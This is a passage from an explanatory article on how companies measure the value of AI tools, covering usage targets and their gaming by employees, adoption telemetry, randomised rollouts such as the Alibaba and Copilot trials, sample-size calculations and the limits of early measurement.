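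If a company rewards a high acceptance rate, the easiest way to raise it is to stop checking the AI's work. Young points out that a team that approved everything without checking would have excellent figures, with many completed tasks and few overrides. The records are also hard to keep, because software has to recognise that an edit on Thursday replaced something an agent wrote on Tuesday, and many systems don't log that connection. Young has specified the idea but not built it.

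Salesforce counts "Agentic Work Units", which are meant to measure completed work instead of tokens. This has the same weakness as Amazon's switch to counting shipped code, since people can complete work that nobody wanted.

An organisation can also read a random sample of its queries to estimate how many are pointless. If 31% of a company's queries were repeated or off-task, as at the medical-device firm, a sample of 1,000 would usually give an estimate within about three percentage points of the true figure. But a reviewer often can't tell whether the person needed the answer, and an employee who knows about the reviews can disguise a pointless query as a work question.

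The larger problem is privacy. People ask chatbots about their health, their pay and their managers, and if they expect someone to read their queries, they may move the most useful ones to a personal account. Removing names helps only partly, because the text of a query often reveals who wrote it. Forsgren and colleagues advise companies to report only anonymous results for whole groups, and note that reporting individual productivity is illegal in some countries.

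Young's *Adoption Telemetry* uses logs, without reading queries, to sort people into five stages, from having access but never using it to using AI continuously for substantial work. It reports results only for groups of at least 50 people observed for at least 60 days. Young chose group results partly because works councils, which represent employees in many European companies, would reject individual scores. A person counts as doing integrated work only if at least 60% of their sessions run to 12 or more turns and at least 55% of their tasks succeed.

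These details can distinguish between problems that would look the same in a usage count. Two of Young's simulated teams got the same overall score, 49.9 out of 100. One team used AI only for short tasks, which mostly succeeded. The other attempted long tasks and succeeded only 34.5% of the time. The first team may need to reorganise its work around the tool, while the second needs training or a better tool.

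Young concedes that people who know about the measurement can still "perform adoption". They could stretch a chat to 12 turns and mark the task as successful, although keeping this up for weeks takes more effort than sending a query a month. The system can also be wrong when nobody is gaming it. A team that automates a weekly report with an agent will send it fewer prompts, and the system would classify this as people giving up on AI. Even accurate stages would measure only how deeply people use AI, not whether their work is worth more.

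### Rolling out a tool in random order

The most convincing way to measure whether an AI tool improves results is to give it to teams in random order. The company first chooses an outcome, such as problems solved per hour, and a date for checking it. All teams eventually get the tool, but the company draws lots to decide which get it first, and compares them with the teams still waiting.

Choosing the outcome beforehand matters because a company that checks 20 measures of a useless tool can expect about one to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level. People also have less reason to manipulate the outcome if it doesn't affect their pay, though a manager who championed the tool might still give extra help to the teams that get it first.

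The delay before everyone gets the tool can be short. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent in customer service at Alibaba in August 2024. The company collected 14 days of baseline data on 647 workers, gave a random group the agent for 17 days, and gave it to everyone the next day. Customer service suits such trials because each worker handles many similar chats, and this trial covered more than 680,000 chats.

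Programming is harder to measure. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company trials of GitHub Copilot from 2022 and 2023, when it only completed lines of code. One company invited its teams to use it in random order over about two months. Across 4,867 developers, those who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks, but the plausible range was 6% to 46%.

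That range is wide partly because output varied a lot. Before the trial, Microsoft's developers averaged 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, because many weeks had none. Take-up was also slow. In the first two weeks, 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access signed up, and the share reached 42.5% only after reminders the following February. By April, the comparison group was asking for the tool too, and the company ended the trial early.

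METR found that many people now refuse to work without AI, which makes withholding it even harder. A company can avoid this problem by letting everyone keep the tools they have and randomising who gets something new, such as a more expensive model, a larger token budget or a training course.

### How many people does a trial need?

A standard formula gives the smallest difference that a trial with two equal groups can reliably detect:

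smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × *s* × √(2/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of people in each group and *s* is the standard deviation of output between people, on a logarithmic scale so that small differences can be read as percentages. The 2.8 comes from the common choices of a 5% chance that a useless tool appears to make a difference and an 80% chance that a real effect of the stated size shows up (the trial's "power").

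Suppose *s* is 0.5, so that someone one standard deviation above average produces about 1.6 times as much as a typical colleague. With 200 people in each group, √(2/200) is 0.1, and the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.14, or about 14%. If a tool raised output by 5%, the comparison would probably miss it.

A trial can detect smaller differences if the company has data on each person's earlier output and adjusts for it. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the improvement. If earlier and later output have a correlation of *r*, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*², and so the smallest detectable difference by √(1 − *r*²). With a correlation of 0.8, the smallest detectable difference falls by 40%.

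| People in each group | Smallest detectable difference | With baseline data (correlation 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28% | 17% |
| 200 | 14% | 8.4% |
| 2,000 | 4.4% | 2.7% |

To detect a 5% gain, the company would need nearly 1,600 people in each group, or about 565 with the baseline data. Both figures are optimistic. If only half the people given the tool use it, a 5% gain among users shrinks to 2.5% across the group, and the trial needs four times as many people. It also needs more people if the company assigns whole teams to each group instead of individuals, because teammates' output tends to rise and fall together.

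Many firms can't detect a 5% gain in output on their own, even though it could be worth a lot to them. For a firm with 400 employees who each cost $100,000 a year, it would be worth about $2 million a year. If the tool costs $400 a person, it pays for itself with a gain of just 0.4%, but detecting a gain that small would take a trial with about 88,000 people in each group, even with baseline data. So a cheap tool may still be worth buying if a small trial finds no effect. Small trials are more useful for expensive tools, which need a large gain to justify their cost.

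This helps explain why firms count usage. A company might run a trial for months with 200 people in each group and no baseline, and learn that the effect was somewhere between a 5% loss and a 15% gain. Its dashboard can immediately show that 83% of staff used AI last week. The usage figure is far more precise, but it doesn't measure whether AI improved results.

Firms could pool their results, as Cui and colleagues did for three firms. However, trials are expensive to organise, and most employees don't work at the kind of firm that is willing to run them. *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) notes that these firms tend to be large and well resourced.

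### Removing the target as a test

A company that already has a usage target can run a cheaper test by lowering or removing the target in some units first and seeing which uses of AI disappear. The medical-device firm did this by accident when it cut its quota at different times in different units. A company that planned the test could choose the units at random. It could also tell their staff clearly that nobody will judge them on usage, and keep the logs from their managers, because cautious employees will otherwise keep padding their usage.

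This test needs far fewer people than a trial of output because the effect is likely to be larger. Even if *s* were 1, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall of a third in usage, though the test would need somewhat more people if whole branches switch together. The company also saves money on any tokens that people stop wasting.

The company should still check which uses disappeared after it dropped the target. If most of the lost queries were repeats, the target was producing theatre. If people stopped using the tool to prepare for customer visits, the target was doing some good, and the company can restore it or offer training. The remaining use may be only habit, but dropping the target can remove many of the queries made just to meet it before the company pays for a harder test of results.

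### What could measurement miss?

Measuring results too early can lead an organisation to cancel a project that was about to succeed. In its report on returns, DORA expects AI adoption to follow a J-curve, in which results dip before they improve, and warns that leaders often mistake the dip for failure and withdraw funding. If a tool takes three months to learn, a 17-day trial would mostly measure how beginners perform with it.

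DORA also says nobody can predict how deep the dip will be or how long it will last. Its chart ends in "eventual exponential growth", an optimistic assumption from a company that sells AI. Managers can avoid endless extensions by setting two dates at the start, perhaps one after three months to check for serious faults and one after a year to judge results.

A random-order rollout can also test whether learning the tool early has a lasting benefit. Once everyone has the tool, the company can compare the people who started first with those who started last. If the early group still does better a year later, the extra practice probably helped. Waiting would have done little harm if the late group catches up within weeks. In Cui and colleagues' Microsoft trial, 75.6% of the early group had adopted Copilot by January 2024, compared with 64.0% of the group that got access in April 2023, so an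 early start had a lasting association with adoption, though not necessarily with better results.

Some benefits are hard to count however long a company waits. Suppose an engineer spends $300 on tokens to build a prototype, which shows that a planned $500,000 project won't work. The company avoids wasting money on the project, but dashboards don't record that saving. Such savings are also rare and large, so including them in a trial would make its results noisier.

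A team can make this kind of value easier to see by writing down its plan before it builds a prototype and its decision afterwards. People could game this too, by proposing doomed projects and then cancelling them. A manager who knows the work can usually spot this, but has to read the notes and ask about them, which takes longer than checking a token count.
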